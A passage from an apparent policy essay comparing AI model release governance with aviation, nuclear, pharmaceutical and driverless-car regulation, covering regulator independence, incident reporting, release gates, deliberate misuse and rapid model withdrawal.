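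AI is closest to the shuttle in the second column, because the organisation that wants to launch also decides whether launching is safe. An outside regulator is better placed to refuse, as the DMV did with Waymo. But independence is a matter of degree, and the FAA gave way to Boeing despite being legally separate from it.

People who can stop an unsafe activity need information as much as formal power. Boeing withheld facts about MCAS from the FAA, California's officials said they had not seen the crucial part of Cruise's video, and NASA's senior managers had not heard about the waivers. In each case, someone who could have stopped the activity lacked a fact that others already had. As a partial remedy in aviation, American pilots and other staff have been able since 1976 to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. This gives them less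 reason to hide a near miss than if they had to report it directly to the FAA.

Researchers have also compared AI governance directly with these sectors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the developers' frameworks partly on whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and specifies who verifies its decisions. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours meets the first criterion, but AI thresholds based on a model's abilities generally don't.

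*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from nuclear regulation. It describes the research on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" that AI can build on proven methods, including incident reporting and investigation. That optimism is reasonable for reporting, which an AI company could start immediately. It is less convincing for release gates. The older sectors needed accidents, new laws and decades of practice to make their gates work, and political or commercial pressure still weakens them.

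### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug stays the same after approval, so the results of a four-year trial still apply to the product on sale. Anthropic went through four versions of Mythos in about seven months. If every new version had to repeat a process modelled on drug trials, models would be out of date by the time they were approved. Regulators in other sectors let companies reuse older evidence, but this can be dangerous when the product has changed. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1960s design, and the new part of the design caused the crashes. Google's dispute over whether Deep Think was a new model raises the same difficulty. Driverless cars are a better guide because their software also changes often, though it is easier to test how a car handles a construction zone than whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

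Deliberate misuse is a more basic difference. A drug's side effects occur at roughly the same rate in a good trial as in similar patients later, but an attacker looks for weak points and can share them. A jailbreak that none of the first 3,000 users found may work for all of the next million once somebody publishes it, so a small trial can't establish the eventual rate of misuse. Aviation and nuclear power do plan for sabotage, but they rely on guards, locked doors and staff checks, and an AI company can't physically guard against each customer. The rules for dangerous medicines are a closer parallel, since a patient registry controls both who gets the drug and how they use it.

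Catastrophic AI misuse has also been too rare to measure. If developers had made 30 major releases without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be almost 10%, because at that risk there would be about a 5% chance of 30 safe releases in a row. Aviation has the same problem with new designs, since 2,000 hours of test flights can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. But aircraft engineers can estimate that rate by combining the known failure rates of sensors, pumps and other parts. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a language model, or for the people who might try to misuse it.

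An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers has one advantage over all five sectors, because it can record how people use the model and withdraw it from everyone within minutes. Boeing needed airlines to park their aircraft, and the FDA has to persuade doctors to stop prescribing a drug. But fast withdrawal helps only if the developer notices the danger in time, and it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied.
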